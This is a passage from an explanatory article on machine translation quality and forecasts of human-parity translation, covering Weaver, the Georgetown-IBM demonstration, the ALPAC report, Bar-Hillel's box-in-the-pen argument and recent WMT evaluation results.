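# Machine translation quality and the forecasts of human-quality translation, from 1949 to 2026

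## What "human-quality translation" can mean

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one human language into another. Researchers took it up soon after the first electronic computers appeared. Since 1949, some people have predicted when machines would translate as well as humans, and others have argued that they never would. Whether a forecast came true depends heavily on what its author meant by "as well as humans". The phrase has covered everything from a translation that gives a rough idea of what a Russian scientific paper contains to one that a publisher could print without checking.

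The source text is the text to be translated. A reference translation is a human translation of that text, which evaluators use to score machine output. They sometimes use a formula such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that the two translations share. In post-editing, a human corrects machine output. Much commercial "human" translation now consists of post-editing, so the distinction between human and machine translation is not always clear.

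### Four families of systems

In rule-based translation, people write a dictionary and a grammar, and the program applies them. *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2005) describes the earliest systems as mostly large bilingual dictionaries with some rules for ordering the output words. Later systems analysed the grammar of the sentence first, and many projects of the 1980s converted the sentence into an intermediate representation before producing the translation.

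Statistical translation uses probabilities in place of hand-written rules. Around 1990, a group at IBM published experiments with Candide, a system that used only probabilities. Engineers collect many texts paired with their translations and use them to estimate how likely each word or phrase is to correspond to each candidate in the other language. They also estimate how likely any string of words is in the target language. The program then searches for the output with the highest combined probability.

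Neural translation replaces these separate estimates with one network, which engineers train end to end on paired texts. The network converts the source sentence into lists of numbers and produces the translation piece by piece, basing each piece on the source and the pieces already produced.

A large language model is also a neural network, but its developers train it mainly to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of which comes without a translation. It can then do many tasks on request, including translation. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* on the 2025 round of WMT, the yearly conference at which research teams and companies compare their systems. They gave general-purpose models a plain instruction with no worked examples and, where the model could handle it, a whole document at a time. All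 but one of the outside entries that year used a language model in some form.

### Five standards, from weakest to strongest

Forecasters have used at least five standards:

1. Gist: a reader can find out what the text is about and roughly what it claims.
2. Amateur quality: the output is about as good as the work of a person who is fluent in both languages but has no training in translation.
3. Professional parity: in a stated test, on one kind of text, qualified raters judge the output no worse than a professional's translation.
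4. Publishable quality: the text can go to print without revision.
5. General quality: all of this holds across most languages and most kinds of text.

Some users could get the gist of a text from machine translation decades ago. Hutchins writes that in the 1960s, the small readership for Russian scientific and technical documents accepted crude, unrevised output because it came quickly. Companies and administrations that wanted to publish documents in several languages could not have used such output.

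A translation can meet one standard of quality but not another. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) prints a strong neural system's translations of Chinese news beside two professional versions. In an article on the sweet potato, the system wrote that "the introduction of sweet potato has three main lines". A reader can gather that the plant arrived in three ways, so the translation conveys the gist. But a bilingual amateur would be unlikely to write "lines", where one of the professionals chose "channels".

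Professional translators often differ from amateurs in noticing what kind of text they are translating. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) quotes an English speaker who says that someone was "travelling beautifully" that day. The passage never mentions a horse, but the human translator realised it was about one and chose a Czech verb for galloping. One machine version used the ordinary verb for making a journey. A fluent bilingual with no interest in racing could easily do the same, but a professional ought to work out who or what is travelling.

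A professional's translation may still need editing. In a story about the Chinese retailer Suning, one professional wrote that its managers had met Apple's managers "for the purpose of preparing enough resources", meaning to have enough stock to sell. The machine translation, "recently, Suning executives have been meeting with Apple frequently", keeps the meaning and is at least as good, so it reaches professional parity on that sentence, though a copy-editor would still want to move "recently".

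General quality is a property of a system, so no single translated text can distinguish it from publishable quality, but translating one sentence into two languages can. Zouhar and colleagues asked several leading systems to translate "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used *sestra*, a feminine word for "nurse", although both nurses must be men. The problem would not arise if the same systems translated the sentence into a language whose word for "nurse" has no gender.

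The list combines two scales, quality and breadth, and a forecast can be low on one and high on the other. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. The survey's translation question described a system about as good as a fluent but unskilled human "for most types of text, and for most popular languages", with Czech, Chinese and Arabic as examples of hard ones. That is amateur quality with very wide breadth. The paper's abstract shortens this to a prediction that AI will outperform humans at "translating languages (by 2024)", and the caption of its main chart describes every milestone as expert or professional performance. A reader could therefore take three different standards from one survey question. Professional parity on Chinese news would be the opposite case, high quality over a narrow range,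 and a system could reach it without coming near an amateur's level in a language with little training text. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term "fully automatic high-quality translation", meaning output as good as a qualified translator's with no human help, belongs toward the high end of the quality scale.

### Adequacy and fluency

Evaluators usually split quality into adequacy, whether the translation keeps the meaning of the source, and fluency, whether it reads naturally. To judge adequacy, they have to compare the output with the source or a trusted translation of it. They can judge fluency knowing only the target language, and may do so better without seeing the source.

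Fluency and adequacy can move in opposite directions, even in human work. One of the two professional translations that Läubli and colleagues studied had been heavily edited for smooth English. When raters compared whole documents, they preferred the other professional version for adequacy in 64% of judgements and the edited one in 27%, with no significant difference in fluency. Omissions may explain the preference. In a separate error count of 150 sentences, the edited version had lost meaning-bearing words in 62, against 22 for the other professional version and 34 for the machine translation. In the Suning story, for example, it left out that the meetings were recent. There were only four raters per condition, and one person did the error count, but the gap is wide. Whether a machine keeps the meaning as well as a professional therefore depends on which of these two professionals it is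 compared with.

A sentence also often has several correct translations. Languages do not correspond word for word, and a translator has to choose an order, a tone and how much to spell out. The Suning story opens by attributing the news to a source. One professional translated this attribution as "insider disclosure", the other as "informed sources", and the machine as "people familiar with the matter". All three mean the same thing in different words. A reference translation is therefore one of many acceptable translations.

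The human translation used for comparison may also contain errors. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined WMT evaluations from 2022 to 2024 in which raters marked errors in the human references just as they did in machine output. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments had at least one marked error, though that count includes minor ones. "As good as a human" also leaves open which human is meant and how they worked, which may affect the comparison. At WMT in 2026, the organisers included some human translations made by post-editing and some made from scratch. The automatic judge described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gave the post-edited entry an average rank of 1.3 and the from-scratch entry 13.3. The results of the human evaluation were not yet available, and the judge may simply favour translations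 that stay close to the structure of the source.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast needs an event, a date and a test. The event is that machine translation meets a standard from the list, for specified languages and kinds of text. The date is a year, preferably with a probability. The test should specify, before anyone sees the output, who will rate it, which texts will be used, whose translations it will be compared with, and what result will count as success.

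*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) offers two definitions of parity. On the intuitive one, a bilingual person judges the human and machine translations to be equivalent. On the statistical one, which the paper adopts, their scores show no statistically significant difference over a test set. Anyone can apply the statistical definition, but the smaller the test, the easier it is to pass. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), professional translators checked German-to-English translations and found omissions in 1 of 150 human segments and 5 of 150 machine segments. Chance alone could readily produce such a gap (p = 0.214), so 150 segments are too few to show whether the machine really omits more. A forecaster who wanted a fair test would state in advance how small a difference counts as none, and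 make the test large enough to detect anything bigger.

The 2016 survey question has an event and a date, but it doesn't specify the texts, the raters or how to choose the unskilled bilinguals. The date is the year by which respondents as a group gave the event a 50% chance of happening, so a miss by a few years would not show that they were badly wrong.

Looser wording makes forecasts harder to interpret. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which nine researchers gave dates for "human-level translation". Their estimates of when it would have a 50% chance of existing ranged from 1 to 200 years away, with a median of 10. Some of that spread must be real disagreement about progress, but some may come from the researchers picturing different things, and their answers don't show how much.

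### A worked example: "machines will translate as well as humans by 2025"

This forecast gives a date but only partly defines the event, because it doesn't include a test for human quality. The WMT 2025 evaluation can supply one, since it compared machine output with translations from professional agencies for 15 language pairs. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. The scores below, from Kocmi and colleagues, can be compared within a row but not between rows, because raters and systems differ from pair to pair.

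| From English into | Human translation | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

The forecast came true for Chinese, where ten systems ranked above the human translation, but for Icelandic the machines fell short by ten points. Across the 15 language pairs, at least one system beat the human translation in nine, two systems tied with it in one (English to Korean), and the human translation alone ranked first in five. Maasai, an East African language with little text available for training, formally counts as a win for the machine, but that result is very weak evidence because both scores are close to the bottom of the scale and the raters agreed poorly with one another.

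Results also depend on who rates the translations. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found that professional translators agree with one another more than non-experts do, and separate human from machine output more sharply. At WMT in 2025, machines lost to the human translation in Icelandic, where the raters were paid translators with 3 to 25 years of experience, and won in Serbian, where the raters were bilingual workers from a paid crowd platform. The difference in raters cannot alone explain this, because machines also won easily in Chinese, where the raters were professional translators or linguists. But a different rater can change a result. In the official Serbian ranking, the human translation came sixth, behind five systems. When a translation researcher marked 40 of the documents afresh, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still finished clearly ahead of the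 human translation, but two of the other four systems fell well down the ranking and the remaining two came out about level with the human.

Whether the forecast came true then depends on the standard the forecaster meant. If it was gist, some readers had that in the 1960s. If it was an amateur's level, this test cannot be used to judge the forecast, because no amateurs took part. If it was parity with professionals, the forecast holds for ten of the 15 language pairs, on texts that the organisers had chosen partly for their difficulty. Beating the human translations does not show that a machine's output was publishable, since Kocmi and colleagues caution that those translations may contain errors and did not necessarily get the editing that a sworn translation or a published book would. As a claim about languages in general, the forecast was false in 2025. Systems asked for Egyptian Arabic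 tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, and systems asked for Maasai often produced Swahili.

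## The first forecasts and the ALPAC report, 1949 to 1966

### Weaver's memorandum

In 1947 Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed natural-science funding at the Rockefeller Foundation, suggested using computers to translate. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, traces the idea to a letter Weaver wrote that year to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and a conversation with the British computer pioneer Andrew Booth. Weaver made his case in a memorandum in July 1949. Translating word by word is hopeless because many words have several meanings, and the memorandum proposed four ways around this problem.

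One was context. A reader who sees a single word through a slit in a mask can't tell what it means, but the meaning becomes clear if the slit widens to show enough words on either side. Weaver wanted to know how few neighbouring words would do. He also argued that if written language is at least partly logical, a machine that can draw logical conclusions should be able to handle that part. His best-known suggestion, which came from wartime code-breaking, was to treat a Russian article as an English one in code, which a computer might break by using the statistics of the two languages. He also guessed that all languages share a common foundation, so that a translator could go from Russian to the foundation and then to English.

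Weaver gave no date. He thought perfect translation was almost certainly unattainable and hoped for methods that would keep errors below a stated rate. In his letter to Wiener, he said he would settle for an inelegant but intelligible translation of scientific texts, which is roughly the gist standard. Wiener doubted that even this was possible, because he thought the boundaries between word meanings were too vague.

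The memorandum prompted research at several American universities and at the RAND Corporation. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology hired Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in 1951 to survey the prospects for machine translation, and in June 1952 he organized the first conference on the subject. Booth and a colleague had used punched cards to simulate looking up words and their endings in a dictionary, but most of the other speakers discussed what might be possible later.

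### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

Leon Dostert went to the 1952 conference as a sceptic and came away convinced that the field needed a practical experiment. He had been Eisenhower's interpreter during the war, had set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials, and now ran the language institute at Georgetown University. He knew Thomas J. Watson, the head of IBM, and the two agreed to collaborate. Paul Garvin, a linguist at the institute, wrote the translation rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM turned them into a program. On 7 January 1954 they demonstrated it to journalists and officials at IBM's headquarters in New York.

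The system translated from Russian into English with six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries. An entry could be a whole word, a stem or an ending. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and up to three code numbers, which determined when the program chose the second equivalent or swapped the order of two words.

An operator who knew no Russian punched each sentence onto a card in Roman letters. The program looked up each word, splitting it into stem and ending where necessary, and then followed the codes attached to the dictionary entries. In one demonstration sentence, the word *ugla* means "of angle". The dictionary gave the stem *ugl-* two equivalents, "coal" and "angle", because the Russian words for both begin that way. The stem's first code, 121, made the program check the second code of the next entry, the ending *-a*. That code was 222, so the program chose the second equivalent,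 "angle". The ending had the equivalent "of" and the first code 131, which made the program look for a 23 on the preceding entry. There was none, so the program kept "of" and moved it in front of the noun.

Dostert and Garvin chose the sentences first and built the dictionary around them. Most were short statements about chemistry, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal", and the rest covered politics, law, military affairs and other general subjects. None was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. No Russian word had more than two translations, and the program could check only adjacent entries.

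Some of the codes worked only for the chosen sentences. The Russian verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", among other things. Garvin gave the name Vladimir a code that produced "appears" in "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". He gave the words for "law", "understanding" and "compounds" a different code, which produced "constitutes". The subject of "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry" is "science", but in what Hutchins calls "a bit of trickery", the program took the code from "compounds", which happened to be next to the verb.

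He doesn't think the whole demonstration was a fraud. The program ran and produced its output from the rules. With more dictionary entries, it could have translated other chemistry sentences that followed the same patterns. He is more critical of the general sentences, which were the ones journalists mostly quoted. Garvin had devised the codes for these sentences for the occasion and could not have extended them to ordinary text.

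Sources differ on how many sentences the machine translated. IBM's press release gave "more than sixty", and the Journal of the Franklin Institute's *Electronic Translation* (1954) repeated the figure. The reporters printed only twelve between them. Garvin listed 49 in a 1967 article, and a government committee had printed another eleven in 1966, in English only. Hutchins pools all of these and counts 65 sentences, or 61 if near-duplicates count once, which he takes as support for IBM's figure. But he admits that the committee's eleven may come from another demonstration later in 1954, and without them the total drops to 51. He also suggests that the organisers may have cut the January event short. IBM's figure is therefore plausible but not independently confirmed.

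Several papers reported the printer's speed, two and a half lines a second, as the machine's translation speed. The Journal of the Franklin Institute also gave the time per sentence, six or seven seconds.

### What Dostert forecast

Dostert told the audience that the experiment had shown that electronic translation was feasible. He then made a forecast that people have repeated ever since, usually in shortened form. "Five, perhaps three years hence, interlingual meaning conversion by electronic process", he said, "may well be an accomplished fact". He limited the forecast to "important functional areas of several languages" and stressed that nobody could yet "insert a Russian book at one end" and get an English book out at the other.

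He seems to have used "functional areas" to mean technical fields. The Journal of the Franklin Institute reported that he expected electronic translation to begin with a separate dictionary for each technical subject, because technical words have fewer meanings, and to reach everyday language after more experience. He guessed that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules. He compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk, which suggests he thought the principle was proven and knew how much work remained.

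Later writers often paraphrase the forecast as a claim by the researchers that machine translation would be "a solved problem" within three to five years. They omit the restrictions to certain fields and to several languages, and they replace "may well be" with a definite prediction. The exaggeration began immediately, when a reporter for the *Christian Science Monitor* wrote that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to be translating all languages within a few years. Even Hutchins, who quotes Dostert in full, introduces the quotation as optimism that systems "capable of translating almost everything" would exist within five years.

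Dostert's actual forecast was still bold. He gave a window of 1957 to 1959 but no test of quality and no list of fields or languages. An article he published in 1955 suggests the standard he had in mind. He wanted clear and complete statements in intelligible language, with no editing of the Russian beforehand, though he accepted that the English might need some stylistic revision, as human translations do. That standard is well above a gist translation and a little below publishable quality.

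Other researchers disliked the demonstration. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reports that they objected to hearing about research from newspapers and to the publicity for an obviously incomplete system, and that they suspected the computer had simply stored some of the sentences whole. But Dostert had also wanted to attract money, and he succeeded. In June 1956 the National Science Foundation gave Georgetown a grant, using funds from the CIA. Dostert organised a project with more than twenty researchers, and within a few months they had abandoned the 1954 coding method.

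### The committee and its definition

By 1964 the US government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related subjects over about ten years. The three agencies that paid for the work, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, wanted advice on what to do next. The National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, and published the committee's findings as *Language and Machines* (1966).

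The committee held that the government could justify paying for such research either as good science or as a way to save money, improve performance or meet a practical need. Most of the funding had been for practical purposes, so the committee judged the work mainly on practical grounds.

The ALPAC report defined machine translation as going by algorithm from machine-readable text to "useful target text, without recourse to human translation or editing". By that definition, it said, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, "and none is in immediate prospect". The US Air Force was already putting about 100,000 words of Russian a day through a computer, but this didn't count as machine translation because human editors corrected the output.

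The committee's main example was the Georgetown project. In 1962, after eight years of work, the project tried to produce useful translations and had to post-edit the output. The edited version took slightly longer to produce and cost more than an ordinary human translation. Itek, a company planning a commercial service, also intended to edit its output. Garvin, who had written the 1954 rules and by then worked for Bunker-Ramo, told the committee he would not advise his company to start such a service.

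The committee printed the output of four systems for the same Russian article on space biology. One translation contained "cages of different fabrics in culture" where the article was about cells of different tissues. Georgetown's system translated guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets", a literal version of their Russian name, and left many words in Russian. Bunker-Ramo's system printed several alternatives for each doubtful word and left the choice to the reader. The committee described such output as "decipherable for the most part", sometimes wrong, and slow and painful to read. Some readers could get the gist with effort.

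### Cost and time

The committee compared the Air Force's edited machine translations with three human services. The most important was the Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent work to specialists who translated part-time at home.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | not given |
| Air Force machine output, post-edited | $36 | 109 days per document (44 if urgent) |
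| Outside contractors | $33 | 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service | about $22 | 15 days for 50 pages |

An average document had about 8,000 Russian words, so a contractor would have needed about 75 days to translate it. The machine figure leaves out overheads and the cost of the equipment, so the true gap was probably wider. Post-editing and preparing the final pages made up over 70% of the cost, and much of the delay came from documents waiting between operations. Better organisation could have reduced that delay without improving the translation program.

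Unedited output was much cheaper, at $7.63 per 1,000 words, so the committee asked whether it might be worth using despite its quality. It worked out the saving as

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

Here S is the saving per 1,000 words, C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly pay, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours a reader needs for the machine and human versions. The committee set W at $10, T_H at 0.08 hours and T_M at 0.16, because it believed machine output took twice as long to read. The extra reading time therefore costs 80 cents per reader, so machine output saves $13.17 with one reader but loses money with 18. One agency distributed most of its translations in 175 copies, so the committee concluded that raw output would cost more than it saved.

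Two of the argument's inputs are doubtful. The 175 people on the distribution list may not all have read the whole document. The formula also assumes that raw machine output takes twice as long to read, but the committee had cited a separate test by the American Institutes for Research in which its readers were only 21% slower. With that figure, the break-even point rises from about 17 readers to between 65 and 85, depending on whether 21% refers to speed or to time. However, the formula leaves out comprehension, which in that test was 29% lower in physics and 25% lower in earth sciences than with a human translation. Post-editing reduced the loss to 13% in physics but only to 23% in earth sciences.

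### Carroll's rating experiment

The government had no reliable way to measure translation quality, so John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist on the committee, designed one. He picked 36 sentences at random from each of four passages in a Russian book called *Machine and Thought*. He had six English versions of every sentence, three by humans and three by machines.

Carroll used 36 raters. Half were Harvard undergraduates with a good background in science and no Russian, and half were English speakers who read scientific Russian well. Each rated 144 sentences and saw only one version of each. Carroll shuffled the sentences and did not tell the raters where any version came from.

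The raters first scored each translation for intelligibility from 1 to 9, without seeing the original. A 9 meant the sentence read like ordinary text, and a 1 meant it was hopelessly unintelligible. They then read the original, or in the students' case a careful English translation of it, and scored how much it added to what they had understood. Carroll called this informativeness. A high score indicated a poor translation, because the translation must have lost or distorted what the rater learned from the original. The two scales come close to what evaluators now call fluency and adequacy.

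Students rated the three human versions 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 on average for intelligibility, and the three machine versions 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Carroll defined a 5 as a sentence whose general idea becomes clear "only after considerable study". Every human version was significantly better than every machine version. The six versions ranked in almost the same order on informativeness and on the time raters spent on each sentence.

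The human translations also differed. The best had been published and the second had been dictated quickly, but Carroll found no significant difference between them. The third, also done quickly, scored almost a point lower. Some machine sentences scored better than some human ones, so Carroll advised using a large sample of sentences and at least three or four raters.

The experiment was well designed for its time, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. However, the raters saw sentences out of context and in mixed order, which probably made poor translations harder to understand and slower to read than in a complete article. This matters for the cost calculation, which relies on this experiment for the claim that raw output took twice as long to read. All the sentences also came from one book about cybernetics, so the scores may not apply to other kinds of text, such as chemistry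 papers.

### Post-editing and the supply of translators

The committee also asked 23 translators to translate one passage from the same book and post-edit a machine version of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks, so the machine saved no time overall. However, the four fastest translators produced 34% less when post-editing, while the four slowest produced 37% more. Eight found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, and most of the rest saw no difference. Eleven would have post-edited regularly for less than their translation rate, though nearly all of them would have earned less for the same hours of work.

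A last comparison is weaker than the committee made it sound. Six science editors and the owner of a translation agency ranked five documents from the Joint Publications Research Service against five from the Air Force. The Research Service did better, and the committee called its work "superior" in the main text, but the difference was not significant in a statistical test reported in an appendix. One of the Air Force documents was also an unedited human draft, which nearly all the editors ranked last. The other four, all post-edited machine translations, averaged 355 points out of a possible 700, against 470 for the Research Service. That difference is smaller than the one with the draft included, and it comes from very few documents.

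The committee's other main argument was that there was no shortage of translators. About 500 were registered for work with the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service had some 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, less than the total it had spent on machine translation research. Scientists who needed a lot of Russian could learn to read it in their own field in 200 hours or less. The committee saw no sense in mechanising "a small and already economically depressed industry".

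This argument would have held even if the machines had been somewhat better. A cheap and accurate system could still have been useful, but a research programme to build one by some unknown date is hard to justify when people already do the work at a reasonable price.

### What the committee said about prospects

The ALPAC report's forecasts were about the near future, though people often misremember it as having declared machine translation impossible. Besides "none is in immediate prospect", the committee wrote that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It also conceded that sudden success could not be ruled out, though it thought this very unlikely.

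The ALPAC report quoted at length a letter from Victor Yngve, who led machine translation research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yngve agreed that the output was useless without post-editing and probably uneconomical with it, but he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. It needed basic knowledge that nobody yet had, and he thought it "anybody's guess" how soon that would come. The committee then endorsed continuing the research "in the name of science", but not in the expectation of better practical translation. Bar-Hillel had argued in 1960 that unaided machines could never match a good translator, but the committee's case did not depend on his argument.

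The recommendations fit this reading. The committee wanted the government to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without expecting practical results soon. For translation, it recommended work on evaluation methods, on delays and costs, on faster human translation, and on aids such as specialised glossaries. It had seen a promising example in Mannheim, where a German military agency gave translators a computer-printed list of the technical terms in each text. In a small trial, translators took on average 66% longer without the list and made a third fewer errors with it.

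Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy committee that reviewed the report, attached a letter explaining the reviewers' fear that the report, "read in isolation", might end support for computational linguistics too. He passed on Pierce's estimate that the field deserved $2.5 to $3 million a year, spread over four or five centres.

### Criticisms, and the case for the committee

Hutchins objects most to the committee's use of the 1954 demonstration. The committee set the demonstration's eleven sentences beside then-recent output and invited readers to notice that the earlier ones were more readable. He considers the comparison invalid because Dostert and Garvin had tailored their system to a few sentences to attract attention, while later researchers were trying to translate whole articles that they had not chosen for the purpose.

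Hutchins is right that the comparison doesn't show whether the field had gone backwards, but he goes too far in suggesting that the committee failed to see how artificial the 1954 demonstration was. The National Academy of Sciences report describes the demonstration's sentences as "simple, or selected, text" and calls such early results "deceptively encouraging". A footnote adds that excellent output on selected text had no practical significance. Hutchins mostly agrees with the committee on this point, since he also holds that the demonstration misled the public and helped make later funding too generous.

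The inquiry's narrow scope is a more serious problem. Three American agencies wanted to know about their own needs, mainly English translations of Russian documents, so the findings may not apply to an administration that has to publish in several languages. The committee knew of only two attempts to give analysts unedited machine output and judged both unsatisfactory, although some readers of Russian science in those years accepted it because it was fast.

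Even so, the main finding seems sound. The costs and reading times might be quite wrong, but machine translations would still have been worse than those from the cheapest good human service, and slower to produce once editors had made them usable. Support for this finding also came from within the field. Georgetown had needed post-editors, and Yngve and Garvin, who both worked on machine translation, told the committee much the same thing.

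### Funding after 1966, Systran and Météo

Hutchins writes in his short history of the field that the report virtually ended machine translation research in the United States for more than a decade. It also influenced other countries, though research continued in Canada, France and West Germany. In 1968 the field's American professional body, the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics, dropped "machine translation" from its name. It is hard to say how much of the decline was due to the report. The agencies had asked for the inquiry because they already had doubts, and they might have cut funding anyway after ten years of disappointing output.

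In 1970 the Air Force, whose translation service the committee had criticised most sharply, replaced its old system with Systran, a rule-based Russian-to-English system. Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project, had developed it. The Commission of the European Communities adopted an English-to-French version in 1976 to help with its growing volume of documents. Systran gave readers the gist of a text and translators a draft to correct. That counts against the committee's view that there was no predictable prospect of useful machine translation, at least for readers who could manage with the gist. It does not show that machines could produce good translations of general text without an editor.

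Météo, which a group at the University of Montreal developed in the mid-1970s, came closer to translating without human help. It translated Canadian weather bulletins from English into French, and most of its output reached the public with little or no correction. Weather bulletins repeat a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, so the developers could write rules for nearly everything that came up. When a sentence did not fit the rules, the system passed it to a human translator.

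This applied the 1954 approach to a kind of text that really was that limited, and that people needed every day. Dostert had claimed in 1955 that his experiment showed no need for editing before or after translation. Hutchins notes that this later proved true only in highly restricted subjects, and gives weather reports as an example.

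## Bar-Hillel's argument that machines cannot translate well unaided

In the autumn of 1958 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel visited nearly all the American groups working on machine translation. When the 1952 conference was held, he had probably been the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on the subject. He now estimated that it occupied the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and cost about $3 million a year. He surveyed this work critically for the US Navy in *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States* (1959) and published a version of the survey as *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). He mainly objected that many groups were still aiming at fully automatic high-quality translation, which he thought they could not reach.

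### What he held impossible

Bar-Hillel made his claim stronger over time. Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote only that accurate automatic translation seemed "out of the question in the near future". In the 1960 survey he claimed to have an "almost" full demonstration that it was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that unaided machines would "never approach" the quality of qualified translators, even for scientific texts.

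Bar-Hillel's claim covers only translation that is both fully automatic and high quality. He agreed that rough machine output was good enough for many purposes, and he expected machines to produce good translations with human help. His standard for quality was the work of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes.

Bar-Hillel did not believe that a machine unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would ever consistently translate well. He didn't say whether a machine that could learn would succeed. Yngve's group still hoped for full automation, and Bar-Hillel predicted that this hope would lead them to study learning machines.

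### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel makes the argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a boy called Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumes that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Anyone with enough English picks the enclosure at once. He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

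Readers understand "pen" correctly because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, although the story doesn't mention sizes. Bar-Hillel was answering Weaver's suggestion that enough neighbouring words would settle the meaning of any word. He agreed that they would for an intelligent reader, but thought Weaver had wrongly assumed that they would for a computer too.

When Bar-Hillel tried the example on colleagues, they first asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and that this was "utterly chimerical". People know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

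The argument has four premises:

1. To match a qualified translator, a machine must choose the right sense of ambiguous words.
2. Some of these choices depend on facts about the world that the text does not state.
3. There is no limit to the facts that might be needed.
4. Nobody can give a machine all these facts, or the ability to infer them when a person would.

He concluded that an unaided machine would sometimes choose wrongly, and that a human would therefore have to correct its output. He admitted he had no idea how often such sentences came up. They might be rare in scientific writing, and a whole article might contain none.

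Bar-Hillel was also pessimistic about ordinary ambiguity. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settled sixteen of the words and left three options for each of the other four, only 81 renderings would remain. Bar-Hillel called it an "80% fallacy" to think the job was then almost done, because the last fifth of the work would take many times the effort of the rest and a few per cent would stay out of reach. He thought that the methods of 1960 left at least five or six words in such a sentence unsettled.

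### The partnership he recommended

For translations that had to be good, Bar-Hillel wanted researchers to aim for a combination of machine and human post-editor that could compete commercially with human translators. The machine would do more of the work as programs improved, but he saw no reason to expect it to do all of it.

To be practical, the partnership first needed a machine that could read print, because typing Russian text into a computer cost at least a quarter of a cent per word, when a human translation cost one to three cents. It also needed better dictionaries, and experiments on how to divide the work. For example, a typist can see at a glance whether a full stop ends a sentence, but a program might need a complex and costly routine to decide.

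Bar-Hillel warned against programs that always print one smooth translation and are right about 95% of the time. Readers would have few clues to which sentences were wrong, and might act on a mistake. He wanted a program to list several renderings whenever it could not decide, and never to pick one merely because it was the most common. Parts of this plan did badly a few years later, when the ALPAC committee examined post-editing and output with alternatives.

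### Ambiguity and knowledge of the world

Translators do not always have to resolve an ambiguity. Bar-Hillel noted that a language might have one word for both kinds of pen, though he thought this extremely unlikely. Italian *la sua macchina* and French *sa voiture* can both mean "his car" or "her car", so a translator between those languages can often leave the question open, but a translator into English has to choose. The first premise therefore holds for many sentences, but which sentences those are depends on the pair of languages.

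Margaret Masterman, who led a research group in Cambridge, attacked the claim that readers need outside knowledge. In *Fictitious Sentences in Language*, Masterman (1959) called the argument "all but self-refuting", because English speakers did not understand the test sentence anyway. Her evidence was a small experiment by a colleague. In *Human Translateability Test*, Ellis (1959) read "The box was in the pen" and "The inkstand was in the pen" to eight people. One said it made no sense, and others asked whether "pen" meant a pig-pen or a penitentiary.

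Those replies concern the sentences on their own, whereas Bar-Hillel's claim was about the sentence in its story. One reply even supports his argument, because the listener who objected that "an inkstand can't possibly be in a pen" was thinking of a writing pen and using knowledge of its size.

Researchers later built tests out of this kind of sentence. In a Winograd schema, changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. *WinoWhat* (2025) gives the classic example: the trophy didn't fit in the brown suitcase because it was too big, or too small. "It" refers to the trophy if the word is "big" and to the suitcase if the word is "small". French speakers would normally use *il* for the trophy and *elle* for the suitcase, so a translator into French has to work out which one "it" refers to. The second premise therefore seems right.

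### Are the facts unlimited?

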